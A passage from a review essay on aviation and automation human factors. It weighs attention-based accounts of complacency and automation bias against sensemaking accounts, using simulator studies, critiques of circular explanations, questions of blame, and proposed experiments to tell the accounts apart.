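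The researchers used the simulator's data to score four steps of the standard recovery. The table gives the number of pilots, out of 20, who did each step correctly. The effect size is Cohen's d, for which 0.5 is usually called medium and 0.8 large.

| Step | Expected stall | Surprise stall | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the autothrottle before using the controls | 11 | 6 | 0.69 |
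| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 | 1.23 |
| Push down enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 | 0.61 |
| Use the trim to help hold the nose down | 9 | 3 | 0.85 |

No pilot did more steps correctly when surprised, and 14 of the 20 did fewer, but they all recovered safely. The results for the expected stall also show that many pilots hadn't fully learned the procedure, and Landman and colleagues accept that better-trained pilots might be less affected by surprise.

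The experiment would have counted against the sensemaking account if the pilots had done equally well both times. But the result also fits the attention account. Just as the surprise stall began, the researchers asked the pilot to rate how sick he felt on a scale mounted down beside the throttle, so he was looking away from his instruments. Landman and colleagues say this probably affected measures such as response time, which doubled from 2 seconds to 4. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed some pilots who expected the stall but were looking away, and others who were watching the instruments but expected something else.

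The pilots' ratings give the sensemaking account only modest support. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4, so the deception worked. But their average confusion rose only from 2.8 to 3.5, a difference that was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple measures. If the pilots had struggled to replace a frame, they should have felt more confused than that. One of them did say he had the wrong "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

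### Does surprise use up a pilot's thinking?

In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific prediction, that if re-framing takes mental effort, a surprised pilot should have less capacity left for anything else. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight short flights alone in a simulator of a small twin-propeller aircraft. Six of the flights included an event such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or the main display going black. While flying, the pilots listened to a series of digits and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones.

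After each flight, the pilots rated their startle and their surprise on scales from 1 to 5. Responses were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle. Surprise had no significant effect on speed, and neither rating had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had predicted that both would make pilots worse at the task.

The researchers suggest that the events may not have been complex enough to require much re-framing. This is plausible. A display that goes black is surprising, but the pilot can see at once what has happened and look at the backup. But the researchers had chosen several of these events because they were unfamiliar or hard to explain. If a null result can always mean that the events were too simple, the prediction can't fail. A fairer test would first rate how much re-framing each event requires, and only then have pilots fly it.

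The more surprising flights tended to produce slower responses, with a correlation of 0.72. But there were only eight kinds of flight, and the more surprising ones were also more startling. In three of them the pilot also had to struggle with the controls, which would slow responses regardless of surprise.

### Following crews through a bad flight

Both simulator experiments gave pilots little time to think, and Chen's pilots had nobody to talk to. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues studied conditions closer to airline work. They recorded 12 crews in a simulated Boeing 747 and 10 in a simulated Airbus A330, transcribed what the crews said and did, and traced how each one handled a series of problems, a method called process tracing.

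The 747 crews had to abandon a landing because the wind changed. As they climbed away, the autopilot stopped following the heading they had set, with no obvious indication. Then birds hit the aircraft, knocking out one engine and damaging two of the other three. The damaged engines kept surging until the crew reduced thrust. Crews could land as soon as possible or first steady the aircraft and work out what was wrong.

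Woltjer and colleagues sorted each crew's activity into four layers, from small corrections of speed to decisions about where to land. Crews that did well moved often and regularly between the layers and tended to plan ahead instead of only reacting. Counting errors would not reveal these differences, because two crews can make the same number of mistakes and both land safely even when only one of them knows what state its engines are in.

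The researchers also found that their analysis agreed with the ratings of industry experts. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that moving between layers makes crews perform better. A crew struggling to hold its heading has no time to think about its destination, so moving between layers could be a result of performing well rather than a cause. To find out, researchers would have to change how crews move between layers and see whether they perform better.

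### Training crews to make sense of events

*Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (Mohrmann and Field, 2017, revised 2026) describes a project that tried to train pilots to make sense of surprises. In the project's earlier simulator studies, crews that did badly had often felt rushed and wanted to land as soon as possible, so they were trying to understand the problem during the busiest part of the flight. The project therefore designed a strategy that begins with gaining time. A crew first steadies the aircraft, deals with immediate threats and makes a short-term plan. It then repeatedly identifies the situation, acts on it and plans further ahead.

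Of the fourteen crews, seven learned the strategy, four learned it and also had a new display of risks, and three received neither. The training consisted of a document to read, a two-hour session that included practice in the simulator, and a reference card. In the test flight, one engine began to overheat. Lightning then damaged the thrust control of the other engine, while storms closed in on the departure airport. Mohrmann used videos of the crews to score each one on 30 desirable decisions and actions and to log 23 kinds of behaviour.

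The training did not work as intended. The three groups showed no clear difference in their performance scores. Crews who had learned only the strategy spent about three minutes longer on immediate threats than untrained crews, although the purpose was to free up time for the later steps. Some crews remembered the strategy only halfway through a problem and went back over steps they had taken.

Crews who had the display may not have given the later steps any more of their attention than crews with the strategy alone. They were active in carrying out actions for about 20 minutes longer and in long-term planning for about 19 minutes longer, and both differences were statistically significant. But the differences disappeared when Mohrmann and Field allowed for crews doing several things at once.

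Mohrmann and Field also pooled all 14 crews and asked whether those who behaved as the strategy recommends had performed better. Crews who spent longer on short-term planning managed their route worse (a correlation of −0.63), while those who cycled more through the later steps managed it better (0.48). Both correlations are strong and in the direction the sensemaking account predicts.

None of these correlations survived correction for multiple tests, however. Mohrmann and Field calculated 215 correlations between 43 measures of behaviour and five performance scores. At the usual 5% threshold, about 11 would look significant by chance even if behaviour had nothing to do with performance. They found 16, and several of those were versions of the same measure. The study therefore doesn't establish that these behaviours improve or worsen performance, and the description of them as "possible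 performance drivers" should be read as tentative.

The route result also has a simpler explanation. Long-term planning in this flight largely meant thinking about weather and airports, and the route score rewarded good decisions about them. The same person judged both the planning and the route decisions, although other specialists checked his work.

The experiment was too small to show that training in sensemaking is useless. A two-hour session is short for changing habits that pilots have built over thousands of hours, and the three untrained crews may already have been good at handling complicated problems. Mohrmann (2026), in *Why we need more showers in the aircraft*, reports tentative signs that mindfulness training helps crews in ambiguous situations. Mohrmann and Field suggest testing the same crews before and after training in the strategy, so that each crew's results can be compared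 with its own earlier ones.

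## Are "complacency" and "automation bias" explanations or only labels?

Suppose a ship on autopilot runs aground because its satellite receiver lost the signal and the officer on watch didn't notice. An investigator says he missed the lost signal because he was complacent. When asked how she knows he was complacent, she says he missed the lost signal. Her only evidence of complacency is the failure it is supposed to explain, so she hasn't explained why he missed the signal loss.

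Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a wider problem in the field, its reliance on folk models. A folk model is an everyday account of why people do things that sounds convincing although nobody has tested it. They thought that such models replace one label with another, when researchers should break a large idea into parts they can measure. SKYbrary lists some of the labels that writers have swapped for complacency, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction and a low index of suspicion. An investigator who looks for self-satisfaction in the ship's officer learns no more than one who looks for complacency. She would learn more by finding out how often he looked at the position display.

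Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that nobody can prove a folk model wrong. If the officer misses the lost signal, we can say he was complacent, and if he notices it, we can say he wasn't complacent that night, so neither result counts against the idea.

Their remaining complaint was that people stretch these terms to situations they were never meant to cover. Laboratory research on complacency is about people who monitor automation, usually while doing something else. But Aerossurance reports that when British rail investigators reviewed accidents and incidents to track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of them. People walking beside a railway are not monitoring automation. In a near miss near Doncaster in 2015, the whole team agreed that complacency had played a part. They had walked back from the site once that day with trains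 running, and nothing had happened, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. That earlier walk explains their decision quite well, and calling it complacency adds only that the decision was wrong.

### Where the circle comes from

The warning about circular reasoning is older and began with a different term, "situation awareness". In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, John Flach (1995) accepted the term as a description of something worth studying. He objected to treating situation awareness as an object inside the operator that causes errors, because researchers could then end up presenting it as "the cause of itself".

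In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker imagines someone asking why you lost situation awareness. The answer is that you were complacent, and the proof is that you lost situation awareness. Dekker credits the point to Flach and uses it to criticize Parasuraman and Manzey's integrated model, which connects complacency to a loss of situation awareness.

This criticism is a little unfair to the model. Parasuraman and Manzey propose that complacency leads to lost awareness by changing what the person attends to, and researchers can at least partly observe that change. Dekker also writes that Moray and Inagaki had shown complacency to be "nonsense", but their standard of proof makes complacency hard to demonstrate, not meaningless.

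### The reply from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered the folk-model charge in 2008. They wrote that a large body of experiments supports the ideas of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, which researchers can measure through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They also argued that these ideas are distinct from performance and that evidence can count against them. They complained that the critics had caricatured their framework for designing automated systems as "abracadabra", and said that the description contained factual errors.

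The abstract of their reply does not mention complacency, although it was the critics' main example. Defending trust as an explanation does little to defend complacency. Researchers can ask people how much they trust a machine before anything goes wrong, so they don't have to infer trust from a failure. Patton and Wickens's finding that trust and dependence are only weakly correlated also supports the reply, because the two would be strongly correlated if they were the same thing. But complacency is a way of monitoring, so it needs its own defence.

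Experimental results can count against the idea of complacency, because its predictions can fail. Thackray and Touchstone expected complacency and found almost none, and Manzey and colleagues found little support for learned carelessness. Researchers did narrow the idea to people with several tasks, and a critic might say it survived for that reason. The narrower claim could also have failed, but it didn't fail in Parasuraman's 1993 experiments.

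### Measuring the monitoring

An experimenter can avoid a circular explanation by measuring how people monitor separately from whether they succeed. In the life-support simulation, experimenters could tell from the log of opened readings whether a student had checked too little, even if he made no mistake. Complacency in this sense was distinct from error, because some students skipped steps when the aid was right, with no bad result, and others opened every reading they needed and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

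The reasoning can also become circular in a subtler way. If a student opens all the information and still gets the answer wrong, a researcher might conclude that the student looked without seeing, with the wrong answer as the only evidence. Manzey and colleagues partly avoided this by measuring how long students looked at the information and testing their recall, but the recall evidence comes from very few students.

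"Automation bias" has a similar problem under some definitions. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, quote a 1998 definition from Mosier and colleagues, "omission and commission errors resulting from the use of automated cues" in place of vigilance. If the bias consists of errors, it can't also cause them. A pilot who skips a check without making an error as a result would not be biased, although he did the same thing as a pilot whose skipped check led to one. Mosier and Skitka's 1996 definition is better here because it names the behaviour, whether or not an error follows.

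A comparison group can also show that "automation bias" refers to a real effect. Skitka's students without an aid missed hardly any of the events that the aid failed to report, so the aid evidently caused most of the other group's misses. The comparison doesn't show whether the students with the aid were saving effort, deferring to the computer or sharing responsibility with it, so on this evidence the term names an effect whose cause is still unknown.

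Accident investigators rarely have either kind of evidence. They may know what the instruments showed and what the crew said, but they usually have no record of where anyone looked and no agreed figure for how often the crew should have looked. SKYbrary adds that whether people detect a signal depends on how clearly it stands out and how much evidence they want before acting. The ship's officer could have checked his display every few minutes and seen a believable position each time. If the log showed that he had skipped his last three position checks, the investigator could criticise his monitoring without relying on the grounding as evidence. Without a record of that kind, she would be inferring poor monitoring from the grounding and then using it to explain the grounding.

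### From single terms to the whole field

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) widen their earlier criticism. They object that their field treats people as unreliable machine parts and tries to correct them with training, procedures, design and more automation. They borrow the word "irony" from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who used it in 1983 for solutions that make a problem worse. In their view, designers plan for a "worker-as-imagined", who follows the procedure until it stops working and then improvises brilliantly.

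Workers vary what they do, and Hollnagel and Dekker think few systems would work if they didn't. They describe anaesthetic teams who had to monitor rapid changes in blood pressure with new equipment badly suited to the job. Before each operation, the teams went through a long routine of labelling channels, zeroing sensors and arranging windows. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to rebuild it every time. An engineer who saw only the manual would not know the routine existed. So Hollnagel and Dekker want researchers to be curious before they judge, and to ask workers, for example, what is "the stupidest thing we're asking you to do".

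This is good advice for anyone studying a workplace. It is also a reason to hesitate before calling a shortcut complacent, since the shortcut may be how the work gets done. But Hollnagel and Dekker don't discuss complacency here, and their own claim is no easier to test. The same workaround looks like skill if the operation goes well and like a departure from procedure if it goes badly. To find out whether variation helps, researchers would have to compare teams that are free to adapt with similar teams that are not.

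### Does sensemaking pass the same test?

Explanations based on frames can just as easily be circular. One could say that the first officer misread the fuel imbalance because he had the wrong frame, and then cite the misreading as evidence of that frame. In this case there is a little more evidence, because the crew took out the checklist for a leak, which shows what they believed before they shut down the engine. But nobody recorded what the first officer expected to see on the fuel gauges.

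Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, describes how investigators can reconstruct people's "unfolding mindsets" after an accident. They should start by assuming that what people did made sense to them at the time. This is a useful working rule because it keeps an investigator looking for reasons after she has found a mistake. But it has the fault that Dekker finds in complacency if it is treated as a claim about people, because an investigator who can't see the sense in an action can always conclude that she hasn't looked hard enough.

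Dekker shows how a plausible theme can mislead. Investigators of the Cali crash explained some of the crew's errors by their hurry to land. The flight was nearly two hours late, and the captain had asked his first officer to keep the speed up in the descent. About ten minutes later, the pilots took four seconds to accept a different runway. Dekker objects that the investigators gathered these remarks from more than half an hour of flying and ignored what happened in between. He calls the results "tautologies" because the investigators, knowing the flight had crashed, chose a theme that led to the crash and then used that theme to select the remarks.

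A researcher could do the same with a frame. She could decide that a crew believed there was a fuel leak, then notice every remark that fits a leak and overlook the moments when the crew wondered about something else. Dekker's objection to "hurry" applies equally to kinder words, because it doesn't depend on the word being unflattering.

Sensemaking researchers can avoid circular explanations in the same way as complacency researchers, by establishing what people expect before anything goes wrong. Landman and colleagues created an expectation by telling pilots that the stall exercises were over, so they did not need to infer it from the pilots' mistakes. Rankin's interviews lacked this safeguard because every pilot knew how his flight had ended. Complacency researchers have so far done more of this work. They have logs of what people opened and recordings of where they looked, while much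 of the evidence about frames comes from accounts given afterwards.

### Several causes behind one label

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, take a position between the two sides. They accept complacency as one possible cause of omission errors, but argue that several other causes can produce errors that look the same. Their ideas come largely from their research on mammography software. If someone reading a mammogram misses a cancer that the software didn't mark, an observer will probably conclude that the person relied too much on the software, though the miss could have had another cause.

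The reader may have searched less of the image. Or he may have seen the suspicious area and dismissed it because it had no mark. The rules forbade this, because the marks were only there to draw his attention. Alberdi and colleagues also describe a less obvious possibility, that the reader wants stronger signs of cancer before recalling a patient whose image has no mark. He then looks at the whole image and breaks no rule, but still misses a borderline case that he would have recalled without the software.

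Each of these changes can have several causes. Software that catches more cancers usually produces more false marks. Readers feel they have to account for every mark, which leaves less time for the rest of the image. Several obviously false marks around a real cancer can also lead a reader to dismiss the correct mark, an error that comes from trusting the software too little.

Relying on the software can also be rational. Suppose 1 in 100 women screened has cancer, and the software marks 90% of the images with cancer and 50% of those without. (These numbers are invented.) Among 10,000 women, 10 with cancer and 4,950 without it will have unmarked images. The chance of cancer in an unmarked image is therefore about 1 in 500, compared with 1 in 100 among all the women. A reader with limited time has good reason to spend less of it on unmarked images. He will miss some of those 10 cancers as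 a result, and each miss will look like complacency.

Clinics can't recall everyone, so if the software leads readers to recall more patients, the readers have to become stricter elsewhere to keep the total manageable. Alberdi and colleagues point out that readers may become too strict, or may find more cancers overall but miss a few they would once have caught.

The remedy depends on the cause. A clinic could make readers record a provisional decision before they see any marks. That should help if they have been skimming unmarked images, but the extra step takes time, so it could make things worse if they are already rushed. It might do nothing for a reader who has raised his threshold. Telling him to be less complacent would not help either, since he is already examining the whole image.

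This list is much closer to what Dekker and Hollnagel asked for than a new word for complacency would be. But it is so long that at least one item will fit almost any missed cancer, which again makes the explanation hard to falsify. Alberdi and colleagues call their main routes conjectures and say the list is probably incomplete. To choose between the routes, a researcher would need separate measurements, such as how much of each image a reader examined and how the reader rated borderline areas with and without the software.

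Their evidence against complacency is also weaker than it first seems. They found that the software could make readers' decisions worse even when the readers said they mistrusted it. That rules out complacency if complacency means trusting a machine too much. But in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, complacency is mainly about where people direct their attention, and someone who mistrusts a machine can still look less carefully when it is present.

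### Blame

Whether an explanation is true is a separate question from whether it is fair to the operator. A blood alcohol result can explain a car crash and also be used to convict the driver. An explanation based on attention can instead excuse an operator, if almost anyone in her position would have stopped watching. So if a word like "complacency" harms operators in court, that is a good reason to use it carefully, but it is not evidence that the word explains nothing.

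Most of Dekker's 2015 article is about this harm. Joost de Winter had suggested that terms such as situation awareness need only refer to whatever the tests measure, not to anything real in the mind. Dekker replied that investigators and lawyers don't use them that way. He describes a case in which a prosecutor argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people.

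He also invents a cross-examination. A lawyer gets a doctor to agree that good care requires accurate situation awareness, then asks whether he knew that a combination of drugs had caused trouble for his patient 18 years earlier, in another state. The doctor didn't know, and he has no answer. The lawyer's trick works because the standard doesn't limit how much the doctor should have known, and after a bad outcome there is always something that the person didn't know.

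Jovchevski and colleagues, of Delft University of Technology, try to limit what counts as automation bias. They call the bias weak when someone follows a machine without consulting evidence that contradicts it, and strong when someone has attended to that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Both require the evidence to have been accessible, meaning that a person with the right training could have recognised the contradiction with "optimal cognitive effort". If bad design or an unreasonable workload put the evidence out of reach in practice, they would not call the error automation bias. The case of the doctor's 18-year-old record would probably fall outside the definition for that reason.

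The Delft definition connects weak bias with negligence. A pharmacist who approves a dangerous dose on a quiet Tuesday without opening the laboratory page has failed to take the care her job requires. If she makes the same mistake on a busy Friday, she may not be biased at all under this definition, while Parasuraman and Manzey's model would explain her lapse by that same workload. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the model traces the cause of the lapse and the definition is partly about fault. But "optimal" effort is still a harsh standard, since few people manage it for a whole shift.

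Strong bias raises a different moral problem. In one of Jovchevski and colleagues' examples, a radiologist sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient with a significant smoking history. He knows that both are warning signs and thinks the nodule is probably not benign, but he discharges the patient because the software classifies the nodule as benign. His fault is that he gave up the judgement the hospital employed him to make. He wasn't careless in the ordinary sense, since he looked at the evidence. Saying that the software is usually right would give a reason to trust it in general, but wouldn't justify this discharge.

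Deferring to a better judge can be sensible, especially for someone who is unsure of himself. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes rational, but they argue that low confidence doesn't always excuse it. Their example is a loan officer who defers to a credit-scoring system although he knows that its data include too few people with irregular incomes like the applicant's. They also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and others in which people decided whether to cooperate with a partner. Among those who thought their partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when they were given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. This is good evidence that people will act against their own assessment, but not that they are always wrong to do so.

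Their main example of strong bias is circular in the same way. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's estimate. Switching improved the answer 29 times and worsened it 38 times, and Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as automation bias. Yet the experts may have reasoned in the same way all 67 times. It would be fairer to judge the habit of switching as a whole than to call each switch biased or sensible according to its result. Overall, switching did slightly more harm than good in this study.

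The distinction also has no clear place for people who check the information but don't register it. Students in the life-support experiments who opened every required reading had done the check, so it is hard to call them negligent. But those who didn't take in the contradiction can't have knowingly overridden it either. Anyone deciding whether to blame them would have to ask whether people can reasonably be expected to stay alert through a long run of correct diagnoses.

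Some people follow a machine for reasons that have little to do with attention or trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour but preferred to use them because it reduced their professional risk. They also describe doctors who can be flagged as overprescribers, and might lose their licences, if they depart from the recommendations of a system called NarxCare. Training these doctors to be more sceptical of the software would not remove the penalties for disagreeing with it.

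## What does each account predict, and what evidence could tell them apart?

Either account can explain almost any accident after it happens, so researchers need predictions made beforehand to compare the two. Neither account comes with a full list of predictions. Some appear in the papers, and others can be inferred from the accounts with varying certainty.

In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe how Nadine Sarter and two colleagues tested 20 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2007. During the cruise, the researchers put the autopilot in VNAV ALT mode, in which the aircraft would not descend at the planned point. It needed to be in VNAV PTH, which differed on the display by only a few letters. Four pilots made sure the autopilot was in the right mode before the descent. Of the other 16, nine looked at the wrong mode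 on the display and did nothing about it.

The table lists what might have changed those numbers. "Stated" means that Parasuraman and Manzey, or Rankin and colleagues, make the prediction themselves. "Inferred" means that the prediction follows from their model but they don't state it.

| Condition or behaviour | Integrated model | Crew–aircraft model | Same outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing tasks | Stated: people check the automation less and miss more failures | Stated: people have less time to re-frame and may postpone or forget tasks | Yes |
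| Long reliable service | Stated: trust grows and checking declines until something goes wrong | Stated: people see less variation and get worse at spotting early signs of trouble | Yes |
| Clearer feedback about what the automation will do next | Inferred: helps if it draws the eye or makes checking easier | Partly stated: helps people form expectations and notice when they are wrong | Mostly |
| Unexpected context | Inferred: no effect if workload and attention stay the same | Stated: the same failure is harder to identify | No |
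| Better knowledge of the system | Inferred: little effect once people know enough to check | Stated: helps people recognise important cues and re-frame | No |
| A second person | Inferred: helps if that person checks independently | Stated: helps or hinders, depending on what the two tell each other | Partly |
| Reminders to be vigilant | Stated: do not prevent automation bias | Inferred: little effect, because they don't say what to look for | Yes |
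| Looking without seeing | Inferred: happens, as a form of attentional bias | Stated: happens, because expectations guide what people notice | Yes |

The models predict the same outcome in half of the rows, and much of the laboratory work on complacency falls in those rows. For example, Parasuraman's 1993 experiments are good evidence that busy people miss failures, but Rankin and colleagues would expect that too. Evidence that people look without seeing doesn't distinguish the models either, because *Models of Automation Surprise*, which favours sensemaking, accepts that the integrated model can accommodate it.

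Parasuraman and Manzey expect that reminding operators to pay attention will fail, so a failed reminder is not evidence against their account. The row on reminders may look odd because people often assume that an account based on attention would recommend reminders.

Both accounts predict that people will be more likely to miss a failure after automation has worked reliably for a long time, but for different reasons. To test these reasons, an experimenter could give two groups automation that works perfectly for the same number of hours and then fails. One group would watch it do the same routine job, while the other would watch it handle many modes, routes and kinds of weather. If complacency comes from an unbroken run of success, both groups should miss the failure equally often. If the problem is a lack of variety, the group that saw varied flights should miss it less often.

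*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a relevant experiment, although it varied failures instead of successes. The 24 participants used an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced missed alarms, and the rest only heard that failures might occur. The first group relied less on the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors, but they were no more careful about the aid's diagnoses and made just as many commission errors. They seem to have learned to expect one kind of failure, which fits the sensemaking account. The integrated model could explain the same result if people trust each function of a machine separately.

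### Varying workload and the display

Suppose researchers repeated the 747 scenario but varied the pilots' workload and display. Half of the pilots would have little else to do, and the other half would handle a stream of radio calls. Within each half, some pilots would see the usual mode abbreviation, and the others would see a line showing the aircraft's predicted path, which would run level past the point where the descent should begin. Both displays would need the same size, brightness and position, or the clearer one might simply attract more attention.

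The researchers would then count the pilots who corrected the mode in time. The percentages below are invented to show what different results would mean.

| Pattern | Light work, usual display | Light work, clear display | Heavy work, usual display | Heavy work, clear display | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only workload matters | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% | Favours the attention account |
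| Only the display matters | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% | Favours the sensemaking account |
| Each matters separately | 70% | 90% | 50% | 70% | Each account explains some of the misses |
| The clear display cancels the effect of workload | 90% | 90% | 50% | 90% | Ambiguous without eye movements |
| The clear display helps only when work is light | 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% | Pilots need a clear display and time to read it |

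If the clear display cancelled the effect of workload, both accounts could explain the result. A sensemaking researcher would say that pilots now needed only a glance to understand what the aircraft would do, while an attention researcher would say that the display drew them back to something they had been neglecting. Recording eye movements would help tell these explanations apart. If busy pilots looked at both displays equally often but caught more errors with the clear one, they must have learned more from each look.

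A busy pilot has less time both to think and to look, so workload is not a pure test of attention either. Even if only workload mattered, the researchers would still have to show that the busy pilots had looked at the mode less.

The experiment would also need about 160 pilots, each facing one failure, for the usual 80% chance of confirming each effect. This assumes that workload and the display each change detection by 20 percentage points, as in the row where each matters separately. Landman's and Chen's experiments had far fewer pilots. Giving each pilot several failures would reduce the number needed, but pilots would soon start to expect failures, and the experiment would no longer be about rare events.

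### Sorting errors by what went wrong

Another approach is to find out how each pilot came to make the error. This requires tracking the pilot's eyes, pausing the simulation to ask what she saw, and testing what she knows about the system.

In the 747 scenario, a pilot might never look at the mode. She might look at it but tell the researcher it was VNAV PTH, which means she has not taken it in. She might correctly report VNAV ALT and know that this mode holds the aircraft level, but explain the problem away by assuming that the computer will change the mode in time. Or she might report the mode correctly but think that an aircraft in VNAV ALT descends by itself, which means she has not understood it.

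Errors that pilots make because they didn't look at the relevant information support Parasuraman and Manzey's integrated model. That model excludes errors of understanding, so those support the sensemaking account instead. Explaining a problem away also fits sensemaking better, because the pilot keeps a frame despite having seen evidence against it. Looking at information without taking it in is consistent with both accounts.

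Eye movements alone can't sort errors in this way. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot may look at a display while thinking about a holiday or listening to a complicated instruction on the radio. She may also notice a moving altitude scale out of the corner of her eye. They recommend combining eye movements with what pilots do, say, know, and can report when asked.

Nine pilots looked at the wrong mode and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised, but their surprise doesn't reveal the cause, because a pilot who had misread the mode, misunderstood it or assumed that it would change would have expected a descent. Sarter and her colleagues asked pilots how each mode behaves, but to sort the nine errors by cause, a researcher would also need to know which mode each pilot thought the aircraft was in at the time.

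In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey came close to the full design. They stopped the life-support simulation to question the students, which let them separate those who had checked too little from those who hadn't taken in the readings or had knowingly followed the aid.

They also made sure the students understood the system. Each student spent about four hours learning and practising it, including finding faults without the aid, and had to pass a 45-minute test before taking part. This was sensible for studying attention, but it removed most of the errors that would have favoured the sensemaking account. A fair comparison would have to include people who understand the system to different degrees, as airline pilots do.

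Errors in which people fail to take in information might also help tell the two accounts apart. Some students wrongly reported a normal nitrogen flow, which was both what the aid's diagnosis implied and the usual value. They may have seen what the diagnosis led them to expect, or they may have given the usual answer because they hadn't paid attention. A better test would use a wrong diagnosis that implies an unusual reading. If students then reported that reading when the display showed something else, the diagnosis must have shaped what they saw or remembered.

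A pause signals that something is wrong, so it probably works properly only once per person. The knowledge test has to come last because its questions could reveal the answer. A pilot may also explain a mode perfectly in a quiet room but fail to recall it in flight. Her error would then look like explaining away when it was closer to not understanding.

### Giving the same cue a different context

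The sensemaking account predicts that the same warning will lead people to different conclusions in different contexts. This is hard to test because someone who expects an event also watches for it. In Landman's experiment, the pilots who didn't expect the stall were also looking away from their instruments.

Experimenters could avoid this by varying what pilots expect a problem to mean, while giving them equal reason to watch for it. Suppose that before a simulated flight, one group of pilots reads a maintenance note about an earlier fuel leak, and another group reads one about an earlier fault in the cross-feed valve. During the flight, every pilot gets the same fuel imbalance, caused by a faulty valve, and the researchers record how long each pilot looks at each tank's gauge.

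If the groups looked at the gauges equally but the pilots with the note about a leak shut down an engine more often, the integrated model would have no obvious explanation. The same diagnosis in both groups would count against the sensemaking account, provided that the pilots had read and believed the notes. If the groups looked at different gauges and reached different diagnoses, the accounts would describe two steps of the same process, with expectations directing attention and attention affecting the diagnosis.

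A loud spoken warning does not guarantee equal attention, even though people hear it wherever they are looking. Mumaw and Billman describe accidents in which the pilot kept pushing the nose down while the aircraft called out "terrain, terrain", in some cases for as long as ten seconds.

Attention researchers also take expectations seriously. Wickens and colleagues criticize earlier comparisons of wrong advice with missing advice for not separating the type of error from how much people expected it. They treat expectation as something to control so that the comparison is fair, whereas sensemaking researchers treat it as the main thing to study.

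### Moving information between crew members

The sensemaking account's most distinctive claim is that a crew can fail because of how information passes between its members, even if nobody's attention lapses. To test this, researchers would have to change what one person tells another while keeping each person's attention the same.

The fuel-leak story suggests a simple experiment. An actor plays the first officer, and the captain returns from a break to a fuel warning. In half of the flights the actor says, "We have a fuel leak," and in the other half he says, "The tanks differ by 600 kilos." Either way, he then points to the same gauges, and the captain has the same amount of time to read them. If more captains found the faulty valve after the neutral report, the difference would come from what the first officer said. An attention researcher could reply that the captains who heard about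 a leak had read the gauges less carefully, so the experiment would need an eye tracker and questions about what the captains had read.

A stricter version would use crews of two real pilots and vary how the evidence is divided. In some crews, one pilot's display would show both tanks, while in others each pilot would see one tank and have to tell the other about it. Every pilot would have the same number of gauges to watch. If crews with split evidence missed the fault more often, even though the pilots had read and could report everything on their displays, it would be hard to blame either pilot's attention.

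Experiments like this are feasible but rare. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, used eye-tracking data from 17 Boeing 737 crews. He notes that most research has followed one pilot at a time, usually the one flying, and very little has looked at how crews monitor together. The prediction that best distinguishes the sensemaking account is therefore one of the least tested.

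### Are the accounts rivals?

The two accounts may partly answer different questions, although Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, calls them "fundamentally divergent". The pharmacist approved a dangerous dose because she didn't open the laboratory page, and she didn't open it because she was short-staffed and the software had always been right. Both accounts can be true, since automation bias describes how her attention lapsed and distributed sensemaking describes why her situation made a lapse likely.

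The models also overlap, since both include the individual and the situation. The integrated model could fit inside one pilot's loop in the crew–aircraft model, where it would help explain which events she notices and which she misses.

Some researchers already combine the two accounts. *A Model of Monitoring as Sensemaking* treats monitoring as a cycle in which a pilot asks a question about the flight and then works out how to get the evidence to answer it. Her understanding of the situation determines what she needs to check. On this view, a pilot can look at every instrument at the recommended rate and still monitor badly if she isn't trying to find anything out.

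Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, turned this idea into an hour of training for 19 airline first officers. The pilots identified and dealt with problems in simulated flights before and after the training, and their monitoring improved modestly but significantly. The result is encouraging, but all 19 received the training, so some of the improvement could have come from practice in the simulator. The study also didn't compare learning to ask questions with an hour of learning to look at the instruments more often, which would be a useful test of the two accounts.

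People may also make sense of evidence for themselves while relying too much on a machine. In *Mixed Initiative Sensemaking With Automation*, Alotaibi and Baber asked people to sort information about a planned attack. Participants were more consistent when they used their own frames than frames provided for them. But they also tended to accept the computer's confidence ratings even when doing so wasn't rational, which a study of the sorting alone would have missed.

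CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* divides the influences on automation bias into users, technical design and organisations. This is a sensible checklist for an investigator, who might otherwise consider only the user. But the list doesn't explain how these influences affect each other, or which one to change first.

### Where they conflict

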